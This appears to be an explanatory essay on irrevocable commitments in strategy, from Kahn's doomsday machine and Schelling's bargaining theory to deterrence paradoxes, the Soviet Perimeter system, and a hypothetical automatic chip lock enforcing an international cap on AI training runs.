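# Doomsday machines and when an irrevocable commitment is wise

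## Kahn's doomsday machine and Schelling's theory of commitment

A doomsday machine is an imaginary device that automatically destroys all human life if a specified event occurs, such as a nuclear attack on the country that built it. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation (a research institute in California with close ties to the US Air Force), made the idea famous in 1960. That same year, the economist Thomas Schelling published a theory that explains why anyone would find such a device attractive. He argued that a person or a state in a conflict can sometimes gain by giving up the power to change its mind.

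Schelling called this commitment. A commitment is a step someone takes now that removes a later choice or attaches a penalty to it. It is irrevocable if its maker cannot undo it once it is in force. A government that signs a defence treaty makes a commitment, because it would lose standing with its other allies if it then stayed out of a war. It could still stay out, but it would lose that option if it handed the decision to a machine with no off switch.

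Some people now propose to bind states in this way to limits on artificial intelligence. Machines would enforce the limits, so no official would have to decide during a crisis whether to act. Kahn and Schelling examined the same argument as it applied to nuclear war, and Kahn rejected it in the extreme case.

### Kahn's three machines

Kahn described the device in *On Thermonuclear War*, a book based on twelve hours of lectures at Princeton. In the passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he asks the reader to assume that about $10 billion would buy a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its builders put it out of the enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil,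 the computer would set off the device without any further human decision.

How well this weapon works depends on what it has to prevent. Deterrence means stopping people from acting by making them expect to be worse off if they do. Kahn (1960) divided it into three types in his *Daedalus* article *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*. Type I deters an all-out attack on the country itself. Type II uses strategic threats to deter very provocative acts short of that. Kahn's usual example is a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which the United States might answer with its nuclear bombers. Type III is graduated deterrence, in which the aggressor holds back because he fears limited countermeasures, military or otherwise, that would make the aggression unprofitable.

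Kahn thought the machine looked ideal for Type I deterrence, "barring such things as coding errors". It would kill the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev along with his population. Kahn stressed this because most deterrents threaten the people but spare the leader who gives the order.

Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the same device to Type II and Type III. Its computer is equipped to be "well informed" about world affairs. The United States writes a "Soviet Criminal Code", listing in detail every act forbidden to the Soviets, and tells Moscow that the computer will blow up the world at the first violation. Kahn expected some logicians to think that this solved every problem of deterrence at once. He thought it hopeless, partly because the Soviets would rush to publish a code of their own, and partly because nobody can write a clear rule that covers most minor provocations. The first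 disagreement over what a paragraph meant would end the world. The difficulty of writing clear rules affects any automatic arrangement, however mild. The trigger (the observed event that sets off the automatic response) has to be something that a machine can recognise without interpretation, such as five nuclear explosions, rather than something like "aggression".

In Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine, which the *Daedalus* article calls the Suicide Pact Machine, each side keeps its forces ready to destroy the other and neither buys effective defences for its own society. Both therefore die automatically if Type I deterrence fails, and no special device is needed. Later strategists called a very similar posture mutual assured destruction. Kahn wrote that the pact had been NATO policy, "only half intentionally", and had come very close to becoming official American policy. He thought it was dangerous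 because it no longer looked bizarre. Its main attraction over the doomsday machine was that people would be killed by the enemy's weapons rather than their own, which policy-makers seemed to prefer.

### Why Kahn rejected the doomsday machine

Kahn held that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He argued that a doomsday machine does well on the first four. Nothing could frighten an enemy more. It is inexorable partly because an enemy could hardly destroy it in time, since the electromagnetic signal that triggers it travels faster than the shock wave of a bomb that might wreck it. It also works simply enough for people to believe in it, and it doesn't depend on a human being whose nerve might fail out of pity or under threat. It is persuasive because even a simple mind can grasp what it does. It would probably also be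 cheap compared with what the United States already spent on weapons.

Kahn thought the doomsday machine was less likely to be fired by accident or without authorisation than Polaris submarines, Minuteman missiles or bombers on airborne alert, because those systems are complicated and widely dispersed, whereas the machine has very few buttons and its designers could see in advance where trouble might arise. The machine therefore beats every rival on five of the six tests, but he wrote that the chance of an accidental or unauthorised firing would still be too high to be acceptable.

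The doomsday machine fails on control because no human can step in once it is triggered. Kahn argued that even if the machine gives deterrence its best possible chance of working, someone must still ask what happens when deterrence fails, and here a failure "will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically". Replacing the computer with a leader who controls the button would not fix the design, because neither the United States nor NATO, and possibly not even the Soviet Union, would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over everyone else.

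Kahn put numbers on how many lives a country may stake. He thought Americans and their allies would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths if deterrence of an all-out attack failed, partly because they considered failure remote. They would not knowingly buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion. They would seriously consider a weaker deterrent that did less damage when it failed, and perhaps even a dangerous degree of unilateral disarmament. If only expected deaths count, a tenfold rise in casualties is worth accepting if the chance of war falls by more than a factor of ten. Kahn did not make this calculation, and it is hard to see what probabilities he could have used, since he says elsewhere in the article that nobody can realistically estimate the probability of even an accidental war. His argument is about what a public would accept if openly given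 the choice.

Kahn described the machine in order to reject it. He says in *Daedalus* that he discussed it at such length partly to satirise ideas then in circulation, including extreme forms of "finite deterrence", the view that a limited ability to retaliate is enough. If a weapon could look better than every alternative on five counts and still be unacceptable, he reasoned, then either some of the real weapons on offer were also unacceptable, or strategists were talking about weapons in the wrong way, and "very likely both". He had worried that some overenthusiastic colonel would order one, but in two years of briefings almost all the senior officers and civilians rejected it. The exceptions were some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who in his view focused only on making deterrence as effective as possible. Designers of other automatic systems could easily make the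 same mistake, because they will be trying to improve how well the system deters.

Kahn thought that some governments might build a doomsday machine. He wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union would not, mainly because both were content enough with the world as it was. The United States had a great deal, and the Soviet Union expected to get more without running large risks. But a rich, technically able and desperate state, something like the Germany of 1933, might gamble on one. He thought that whether such a state would do so could become the most important question about the device within one to three decades. His rejection of the machine therefore depends partly on how much the state making the choice has to lose.

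### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

Schelling worked on the Marshall Plan (the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War) and then reviewed foreign-aid proposals in Washington. In *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Fontaine (2024) argues that these negotiations over aid between allies, more than the struggle with the Soviet Union, lay behind Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling says he first had the idea earlier, in graduate school, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory (the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose) but had not read the book itself.

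The essay became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Its central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his shortest example, an army burns the bridge behind it and can no longer retreat, so an enemy who hoped to scare it off must expect it to fight to the end. Giving up the option to retreat strengthens the army's position.

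Schelling's example is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows that buyers say such things. Suppose the buyer instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, for a house worth $20,000 to him, so $16,000 really is his limit. If the seller can see the bet, he can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

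Schelling himself pointed out the weakness of this. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, adding that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A contract of this kind shifts the bargaining to another person, and it binds only if that person is hard to reach or hard to pay off. The seller may also commit first, with a binding vow not to go below $19,000. If both men have bound themselves, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

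The game of Chicken has the same structure but a worse ending. In Kahn's description, which he took from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, two drivers race towards each other along the white line of a long road, and the first to swerve loses. Kahn saw that the way to win is to commit oneself irrevocably to driving straight on and to convince the other driver of it. In the best-known version, one driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other can see. In Schelling's version, the driver speeds up until he cannot stop. Only the other driver then has what Schelling, borrowing a term from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash, and he has to take it.

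In a game of chicken, a driver who can still steer has every reason to swerve if the other driver does not, so his earlier vow not to swerve is worthless. The vow works only if he is unable to swerve, and then he dies if he has misjudged the other driver. Kahn used the phrase "the rationality of irrationality" for the idea that it can make sense to bind oneself to an act that it would make no sense to carry out. He added that since both sides can see the advantage, both may try it, and two governments could end up in a war over an issue that neither thought worth fighting for.

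### Threats, promises and credibility

Schelling distinguished two things that people call threats. When a state warns that it will fight if attacked, it is only describing what it would want to do anyway. The kind that needs a theory is a threat to do something that would also hurt the threatener, which he would not want to do when the time came and announces only to deter the other side. Massive retaliation was a threat of this second kind. In 1954 the United States declared that it might answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, describes the problem with this threat: after a small attack, an American president would have to choose between suicide and surrender, and everyone could guess that he would prefer surrender.

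Kahn had made the same observation about retaliation in general. In *On Thermonuclear War*, he says that once a president's anger had cooled, the president would see that nothing could undo the damage, and that revenge might make less sense than making the best of a bad situation (excerpted in Wohlstetter 2010).

A threat is credible if the other side believes it, because carrying it out is unavoidable or will still be in the maker's interest. The same definition covers promises to do what the other side wants or to refrain from what it fears, which their maker may also be tempted to break later. Deterrence needs both threats and promises. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction deters only if it comes with an implied promise of no destruction for an enemy who complies, because an enemy who expects to be hit whatever he does has no reason to hold back. An automatic device must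 therefore reliably respond to a violation and reliably do nothing otherwise. A false trigger breaks the promise to a state that kept its word.

A party can make a threat that nobody believes credible by binding itself to carry it out. Schelling observed that the more certain the response is, the less likely anyone will have to carry it out, and he advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". The doomsday machine takes this advice to its limit by leaving no room at all. Schelling also studied gentler methods, including threats that leave something to chance.

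Scholars disagree about how far governments have followed this advice. Schelling and others read much of American policy after 1945 as hand-tying. Their examples include the alliance treaties and the small garrison in West Berlin, which was too weak to stop a Soviet attack but certain to draw the United States in if it died there. Reiter reviewed the main Cold War crises and concluded that this picture is false. On his account, leaders avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they make flexible commitments that leave a way out. His claim is about what states do, so it does not refute Schelling's logic, but it does fit what Kahn saw at his briefings. It is also a reason to doubt that a government would sign away its discretion, though Reiter's explanation depends on how terrible the wrong war would be, and governments might be less reluctant where a mistake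 would do less harm.

### From the strategists to Dr. Strangelove

Kahn and Schelling both contributed to *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about a nuclear war that an American general starts on his own authority. According to an essay on Kahn in The New Yorker, Kubrick was steeped in *On Thermonuclear War*, made his producer read it, met Kahn several times to discuss strategy, and took the term "Doomsday Machine" from the book. The essay also says that Kahn got the idea, though not the name, from *Red Alert*, the novel Kubrick was adapting. Kahn certainly knew the novel, since his *Daedalus* article praises the clever way its sick general gets round the safeguards, but the praise comes in a passage on unauthorised war, well away from the discussion of the machine.

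According to Reiter, Schelling advised on nuclear weapons while Kubrick was working on the script. In the film, the presidential adviser Dr. Strangelove explains that the machine is credible because of its "automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling", which is Schelling's argument played for comedy. The joke is that the Soviets have built the machine and told nobody. The film also led the public to see Kahn as a champion of such devices. Air Force Magazine's editors, introducing their extract, protested that no one had opposed that way of thinking more than Kahn.

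### Two states and a cap on AI training

Suppose two states, A and B, lead the world in artificial intelligence. Companies in both build their most capable AI systems in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months. Each government would be better off if both held back than if both raced. Each would do better still if it raced in secret while the other held back, and each knows this about the other. So they agree to cap the computation used in any one training run.

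Neither government trusts the other's word or fully trusts itself to punish a violation, since that would mean a quarrel with a powerful rival that is sure to deny everything. They therefore put sensors in every large data centre and build a lock into the chips. If the sensors report a run above the cap in either state, the chips in that state's large data centres lock and stop working. No minister in either government can prevent this. The trigger is the sensors' report, the threat is the lock, and the promise is that a state's chips will keep working if it stays under the cap.

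In outline, the chip lock is Kahn's design, with sensors, a fixed threshold and a response that follows without anyone's consent. The main difference is that Kahn's machine kills everybody, including its builders and the billions who had no part in the quarrel, while the chip lock kills nobody. A state whose chips lock loses money, computing power and perhaps its place in the race, but if the sensors were wrong, its officials will be alive to dispute the error. Kahn's objection that a failure kills too many people therefore doesn't apply to the chip lock, but his objection that nobody can step in applies unchanged.

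## Is there a temptation that binding would remove?

Nobody can step in once the chip lock acts, so A and B have reason to accept it only if it achieves something that their word alone would not. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, traces the problem of credibility to temptation, the attractive way out that the maker of a commitment will have when the time comes to keep it. If a state would keep its word anyway, installing an irrevocable device adds the danger of a mistake and brings no benefit.

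### What A and B gain by cheating

Suppose each government gives every year a single score that combines wealth, security and the risk of disaster. If both states race, each scores 0. If both keep to the cap, each scores 3. If one races in secret while the other keeps to the cap, the violator scores 5 and the other scores −4, because it has fallen behind a rival it doesn't trust.

| | B keeps to the cap | B races |
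|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the cap** | A 3, B 3 | A −4, B 5 |
| **A races** | A 5, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

The temptation, *G*, is the 5 − 3 = 2 that a state gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. The benefit of restraint, *B* (italicized to distinguish it from state B), is the 3 − 0 = 3 that each state gains when both keep the agreement instead of racing.

If B keeps to the cap, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets −4 by holding back and 0 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and score 0 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information wouldn't solve it, because A would still gain 2 by cheating even if it knew for certain that B was keeping to the cap.

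That is true of a single year, but A and B will still have to deal with each other next year. If B discovers the violation and goes back to racing permanently, A gains 2 once and loses 3 in every year that follows. Cheating is then worthwhile only for a government that values each year at less than 40% of the year before. Most governments are more patient than that, so A and B might manage without a lock even in a prisoner's dilemma.

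This good result depends on B noticing the violation soon, being willing to resume the race, and still being able to compete in it. A violator that cheats unnoticed for years collects its 2 each time, and one that gets far enough ahead in a single year has little to fear from B's return to the race. A lock would therefore have to remove the temptation to cheat secretly or decisively, and the strength of that temptation depends on how good the sensors are and how much a short lead is worth.

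### When it is enough to see what the other side is doing

Racing alone might be dangerous enough to score 2 instead of 5, because the violator may lose control of its own system or provoke an attack. If B keeps to the cap, A then prefers 3 to 2 and keeps to it as well. If B races, A still prefers 0 to −4 and races too. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to keep to the cap if the other does and to race if the other races.

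Each government's choice now depends on how confident it is that the other will keep to the cap. Let *p* be the probability A gives to B keeping to it. Holding back gives A an average of 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and racing gives it 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above 80%. Sensors that make each government more than 80% sure of the other would be enough to make holding back the better choice for both. Adding the lock would then remove no temptation, and it might shut down an innocent state's chips by mistake.

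In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They adopt the beliefs that lead some Americans to call for a race, without defending them, and ask what else follows. Those beliefs are that the first state to build superintelligence would win a decisive military advantage that could undermine even a nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

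If all that is true, a rival that saw the project coming would regard it as a threat to its existence. The rival might steal the results, or attack the data centres and chip factories in time to stop the project. The racing state escapes this danger if its rival hasn't noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then the rival isn't racing either. The state could try to hide the project, but that is unlikely to work for something that needs so much power, hardware and staff. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win, but then the race is close and neither side has time for caution.

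The system itself is also a danger. Katzke and Futerman reason that it would give a state a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved very quickly, since with slow progress other states could catch up or intervene. That speed would leave the least time to work out how to control the system, and a state that failed to control it would face something stronger than its own armed forces. Even a system that obeyed would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country's courts, parliament and army.

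Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it overtakes gets 0. (This takes the column player's number first in their table, the only order that fits their description of the game.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. That is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

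A and B need 80% confidence, compared with 11% in *The Manhattan Trap*, because their payoffs differ. In the paper, a state that holds back alone does only 1 point worse than if it had raced too, while a state that races alone does 8 points worse than under mutual restraint. For A and B, those differences are 4 points and 1 point. So calling a situation a trust dilemma doesn't show that modest verification will be enough, because a state that dreads falling behind and sees only a little danger in getting ahead needs to be very sure that its rival will hold back.

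Katzke and Futerman also doubt that binding would help. A commitment device works by changing the payoffs, and they think no realistic commitment between states could do that when survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification and on leaders who understand the danger. The chip lock would be unnecessary if they are right about the danger, and it may be too weak if they are wrong about the danger but right that the prize is enormous.

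### What would turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma

An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how a careful government might still race. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance that doing so would lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. So it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement could change this decision by bringing the 20% below 10%. So could a realistic estimate of the risk of war, which the example leaves out of the 10%. The paper's case for restraint depends on at least one of these effects being large.

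Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that the risk is much higher if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, but a government can accept this argument and still think the risk is small. If it also expects no attack, it will raise the lone violator's score back to 5 or higher.

Their assumption that states want survival rather than dominance matters just as much. The advocates they criticise include Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". A government that valued superiority for its own sake would see something to gain from racing alone, as well as a danger. Concentrated power at home is a danger to citizens, but leaders make the decision, and the risk may not deter a leader who expects to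 hold that power.

The argument also applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look nearly the same and both will spread through the economy. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, though this could change if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites or make do with much smaller runs. The cap that A and B have agreed falls between a limit on all AI and a limit on superintelligence alone. It covers the largest runs, whatever they are for, and some of those will be profitable and quite safe, so the temptation to exceed it includes ordinary commercial gain.

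Nobody has measured these payoffs, which exist mostly in the minds of a few officials. But anyone judging a proposed commitment can at least ask what those officials expect to happen if their own state cheats and gets away with it. A government that wrongly assumes a trust dilemma and relies on sensors alone may be the only one to hold back, with a payoff of −4, while one that wrongly assumes a prisoner's dilemma binds itself unnecessarily.

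### Is it rational to bind oneself to an act one would later reject?

The chip lock also replaces a threat, and a threat brings a different temptation, which is to back down if the other side defies it. Slantchev gives a numerical version of Chicken in which two sides in a crisis choose whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium he finds most plausible, each side escalates with a probability of 20% and loses 0.2 on average. If one side first destroys its own means of backing down and the other can see this, the other gives in and the first gains 1.

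If the other side escalated anyway, the first side would lose 5 instead of the 1 it would have lost by backing down. Kahn called this the rationality of irrationality, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rational person can commit to an action that would be worse for them than backing down.

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation, N, that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because spies or leaks would expose it. N also knows that retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps end the human race. Kavka concludes that N is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The intention does good by influencing the enemy, whether or not N acts on it.

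Kavka then argues that a rational and good leader can't form the intention to retaliate. To intend something rationally is to be disposed to do it because of one's reasons for doing it, and this leader sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. Promising to retaliate, however firmly, doesn't help. The leader would have to become a worse person, one who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives, and Kavka thinks it could be right to try. Alternatively, the leader could hand the decision to people known to be eager to punish, or to machines that retaliate automatically, both of which Kavka mentions.

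In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier took a different view, arguing that if it is rational to adopt an intention because having it best serves one's aims, then it is also rational to act on it. On this view, an act of retaliation that would be senseless on its own becomes rational because it belongs to a rational policy. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, credits Gauthier with perhaps the most sustained challenge to the idea that it is always rational to maximise one's own expected utility.

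The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He agreed with Gauthier that forming the intention to retaliate can be rational, and with Kavka that carrying it out can still be wrong. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction. He also pointed out that Gauthier was writing about rationality and Kavka mostly about morality. The two questions become the same when the aims at stake are good and urgent, as they are for a country trying to prevent its own destruction.

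If deterrence fails, N may be left with most of its people dead and a submarine captain whose missiles can still reach the enemy's cities. Gauthier's 1984 position implies that the captain should fire. Kavka and Lewis would tell him not to. As Kahn saw, revenge would undo none of the damage, and most of the victims would be people who had no say in the attack. Lewis thought that such retaliation against the Soviet Union would mostly kill the regime's "powerless and disaffected slaves".

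Gauthier's case looks better the day before an attack. If N's officers all agree with Lewis, and the enemy knows it, the threat is empty and the attack may come. Lewis answers that N was right to make its officers willing to fire, but that they would be wrong to fire. This seems correct as a judgement of the two acts, but N still has to find officers who can hold the intention. Lewis admits that this is difficult, because implanting the intention would require implanting a desire that clashes with the person's other desires.

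A machine avoids the paradox because nobody has to intend a massacre, and Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without facing it. The harm is the same, however. Whoever builds the machine performs one act, knowing that it may end in the killing that Kavka calls wrong, so the builder has to count the cases in which deterrence fails, as Kahn insisted. Kavka's argument would not justify Kahn's doomsday machine in any case, because it covers only threats whose harm is roughly equal to the harm they prevent, or smaller. A device that kills everyone on Earth in response to five bombs is far outside that limit.

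Suppose deterrence fails and A starts a run above the cap. The sensors detect it, and A's chips lock. B has no reason to regret this, because the lock has stopped the run that B feared. Lewis notes that the paradox doesn't arise when retaliation serves some genuine end. B's only temptation would have been to ignore the violation to avoid a quarrel, and the lock removes that temptation with little downside. A does regret the lock, but it is doing what both states agreed it should do. The paradox is a serious problem for a doomsday machine, but it matters very little for the chip lock as long as the sensors are right.

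Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised. Kavka expected few real cases of it, because bluffing usually works, but he said that bluffing is harder for a group that decides collectively, as a government does.

### Promises without a device

In their agreement, A and B exchange promises as well as threats, and Gauthier has a stronger case for keeping promises than for carrying out threats. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, treats Gauthier's 1984 and 1994 positions as separate theories. The earlier one defended carrying out both threats and assurances, and the later one only assurances.

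Gauthier (1994) retells a story from the philosopher David Hume in *Assure and Threaten*. My crops are ready next week and yours a week later, and we each do better if we harvest together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you afterwards. But I am selling my farm and moving to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you takes work and gains me nothing. If I am the sort of person who would then leave without helping, you will expect that and refuse to help me, and we will both harvest alone.

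Gauthier concludes that I should keep my word even when breaking it would benefit me, because sincerely promising and then helping is the best course of action I can choose as a whole. I might promise sincerely and later break my word, but I can't plan to do that, because a promise made with that plan isn't sincere. If governments reasoned this way and could tell that others did too, A and B would not need a lock.

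Gauthier's farmers, however, are good judges of sincerity and poor liars. Governments have neither trait, and the government that makes a promise may be out of office by the time keeping it requires a sacrifice. Gauthier also allows that a person may reasonably change course when circumstances or values change, which is what a rival fears.

Recent decisions by AI companies give some evidence about non-binding promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that pledge in February 2026, which shows that a promise its maker can rewrite may be withdrawn before anyone relies on it. In the same year, its competitor OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its own work, so restraint doesn't always require a binding commitment.

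Neither event shows which game the companies are in. A company would drop such a pledge in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a trust dilemma if it no longer expected its rivals to hold back. A voluntary pause is also much less harmful to a company than the −4 payoff for holding back alone, because the company can end the pause whenever it likes. The pause may also serve the company's own interests if the trouble is in its own systems.

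They are also companies. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors, while a state may fear for its independence, so states probably feel more pressure to race. But a government can force rival companies to observe the same rule, and nobody can do that for A and B. Company behaviour may still affect relations between states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state.

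### When the temptation grows, or the government changes

Patell and Guest study a possible promise by the United States to its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They fear that without such a promise, rivals might start a war to stop American AI development while they still can. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could give any state lasting dominance over all others, but a government that believes it could may act on that belief.

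One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that AI may make the temptation outgrow any penalty set in advance. If powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, a fine that seems ruinous today may become trivial. Damage to a state's reputation works as a penalty only if other states will be able to punish it later, and a dominant state may not need their goodwill. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least as large as what it would gain from dominance. If A's temptation rose from 2 to 20 while the penalty stayed the same, a penalty that was ample at the signing would no longer deter A.

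This seems to contradict Katzke and Futerman, who think that the more powerful the AI, the less a sensible state would want to race for it, but the two papers are about different moments. A state deciding whether to build superintelligence still faces the risks of war and of losing control. Once it has built the system and controls it, those risks are largely past and the benefits are available, so it could be very tempted to use the system even if it had little temptation to build it. That is a reason for A and B to limit training runs before either has a large lead, instead of relying on promises about what the winner will do.

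The type shift problem is that a government's preferences can change. Game theorists call a state's hidden preferences its "type", which here means how much it would want to exploit a dominant position. Standard models assume that the type stays fixed, but new leaders take office, and the same leaders may change their aims as a dominant position comes within reach. No official has ever held this much power, so a rival can learn little from anyone's past conduct and may assume the worst.

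Patell and Guest work out how much doubt a rival can tolerate. Suppose the rival would lose *c* from a preventive war and *V* from domination by the other state. If *p* is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, the rival's expected loss from waiting is *pV*, and it holds off only while *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. A rival that considers domination five times as bad as war will attack once it puts the chance of such a change above 20%, even if the current government is sincere.

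A change of government can alter the game between A and B. Suppose A's present leaders fear losing control of an advanced system, so they score racing alone at 2, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Their successors think the fear is exaggerated and score it at 5. The treaty and the sensors haven't changed, but A is now tempted to cheat, and sensors that were sufficient for the old government would only record the new one's cheating. A lock that the new government can't undo would still work. This is the best reason for A's present leaders to bind their state even though they feel no temptation to cheat.

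The formula comes from a model of a situation that no government has yet faced. Patell and Guest also say that reassurance becomes easier when rivals are less certain of the danger. A rival may doubt that AI can bring dominance. Or it may expect to catch up within some years, in which case the promise only has to last until then.

Among possible remedies, they distinguish penalties for breaking a promise from measures that make breaking it difficult or impossible. The chip lock is partly a penalty, because the violator loses its computing power, and partly a measure of the second kind, because the run halts. A penalty has to grow as fast as the temptation. Removing the option avoids that problem, but as the prize grows, so does the reward for finding a way to train without the locked chips.

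## Does the other side know about the commitment and believe it?

The chip lock has to influence each government before anyone breaks the cap, so each must know about the lock and expect it to work. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails because the Soviets have kept it secret. The Soviet premier plans to announce it at a party congress the following Monday, but an American general sends out his bombers first. The general wants to start a war that his government would have to finish and could win, and he has no way of knowing that the machine has made winning impossible.

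The same would happen if A built locks into its chips and told nobody. B would go on racing or holding back for the same reasons as before, so A would gain nothing from B. A faulty sensor could still shut down A's data centres.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something like the machine in the film, officially named Perimeter but better known in the West as Dead Hand. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe the system in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link was down, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

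Someone in authority had to switch Perimeter on beforehand, and an official still had to decide whether to launch. Kahn's machine has neither step. Perimeter ensured that someone alive could order retaliation, but it didn't guarantee that they would.

The Soviet government put Perimeter on duty in January 1985 without announcing it. The Western public first heard of it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, described it in the New York Times. In 2009 the journalist Nicholas Thompson published a fuller account in Wired, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system. American intelligence may have learned something earlier, but no Soviet leader had told an American president that killing the leaders in Moscow would fail to prevent retaliation. Perimeter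 could have discouraged an American planner who hoped to win a war that way, but without being told of it, he had no reason to change his plan.

Yarynich gave Thompson a different reason for building Perimeter. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might have had only minutes to decide whether a radar warning was real. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, because someone would be able to retaliate even if the warning was true and the attack killed them. For that purpose, only the Soviet leaders had to know about the system. This is the testimony of one insider, who had reason to see his own work in a good light, and it is hard to know how far the leaders shared this reasoning. But if he was right, Perimeter could serve its purpose in secret, although the secrecy wasted whatever power it had to deter an attack.

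A state may bind itself for internal reasons and never mention it, so a government that assumes its rival has no automatic system because the rival hasn't announced one could be making the same mistake as the general in the film.

### Do people believe an automatic threat more?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an announced system would make a threat more believable. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia is a NATO member, so Britain has a duty to help defend it. Putin publicly warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, but he doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

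They then read a second version, in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon immediately at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crosses the line. Half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision himself. The other half read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically as soon as its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft.

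In the first study, of 800 British citizens in September 2023, the explicit threat had a large effect whether Putin or an automatic system controlled it. After the vague warning, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after the explicit threat. The explicit threat also reduced support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%. Participants who read about the automatic system also put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide.

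Part of that gain may have come from the wording, because the automatic version told participants that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, while a real system might well have an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement and the matching one about Putin's final decision, then ran a second study on about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Participants still found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

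The third study, in October 2024, used 117 Members of Parliament, who are closer to the people a real threat would target. Each MP read all three versions. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the ordinary nuclear threat and 39.1% after the automatic one. The gap between the last two figures is too small to distinguish from chance. Yet the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic.

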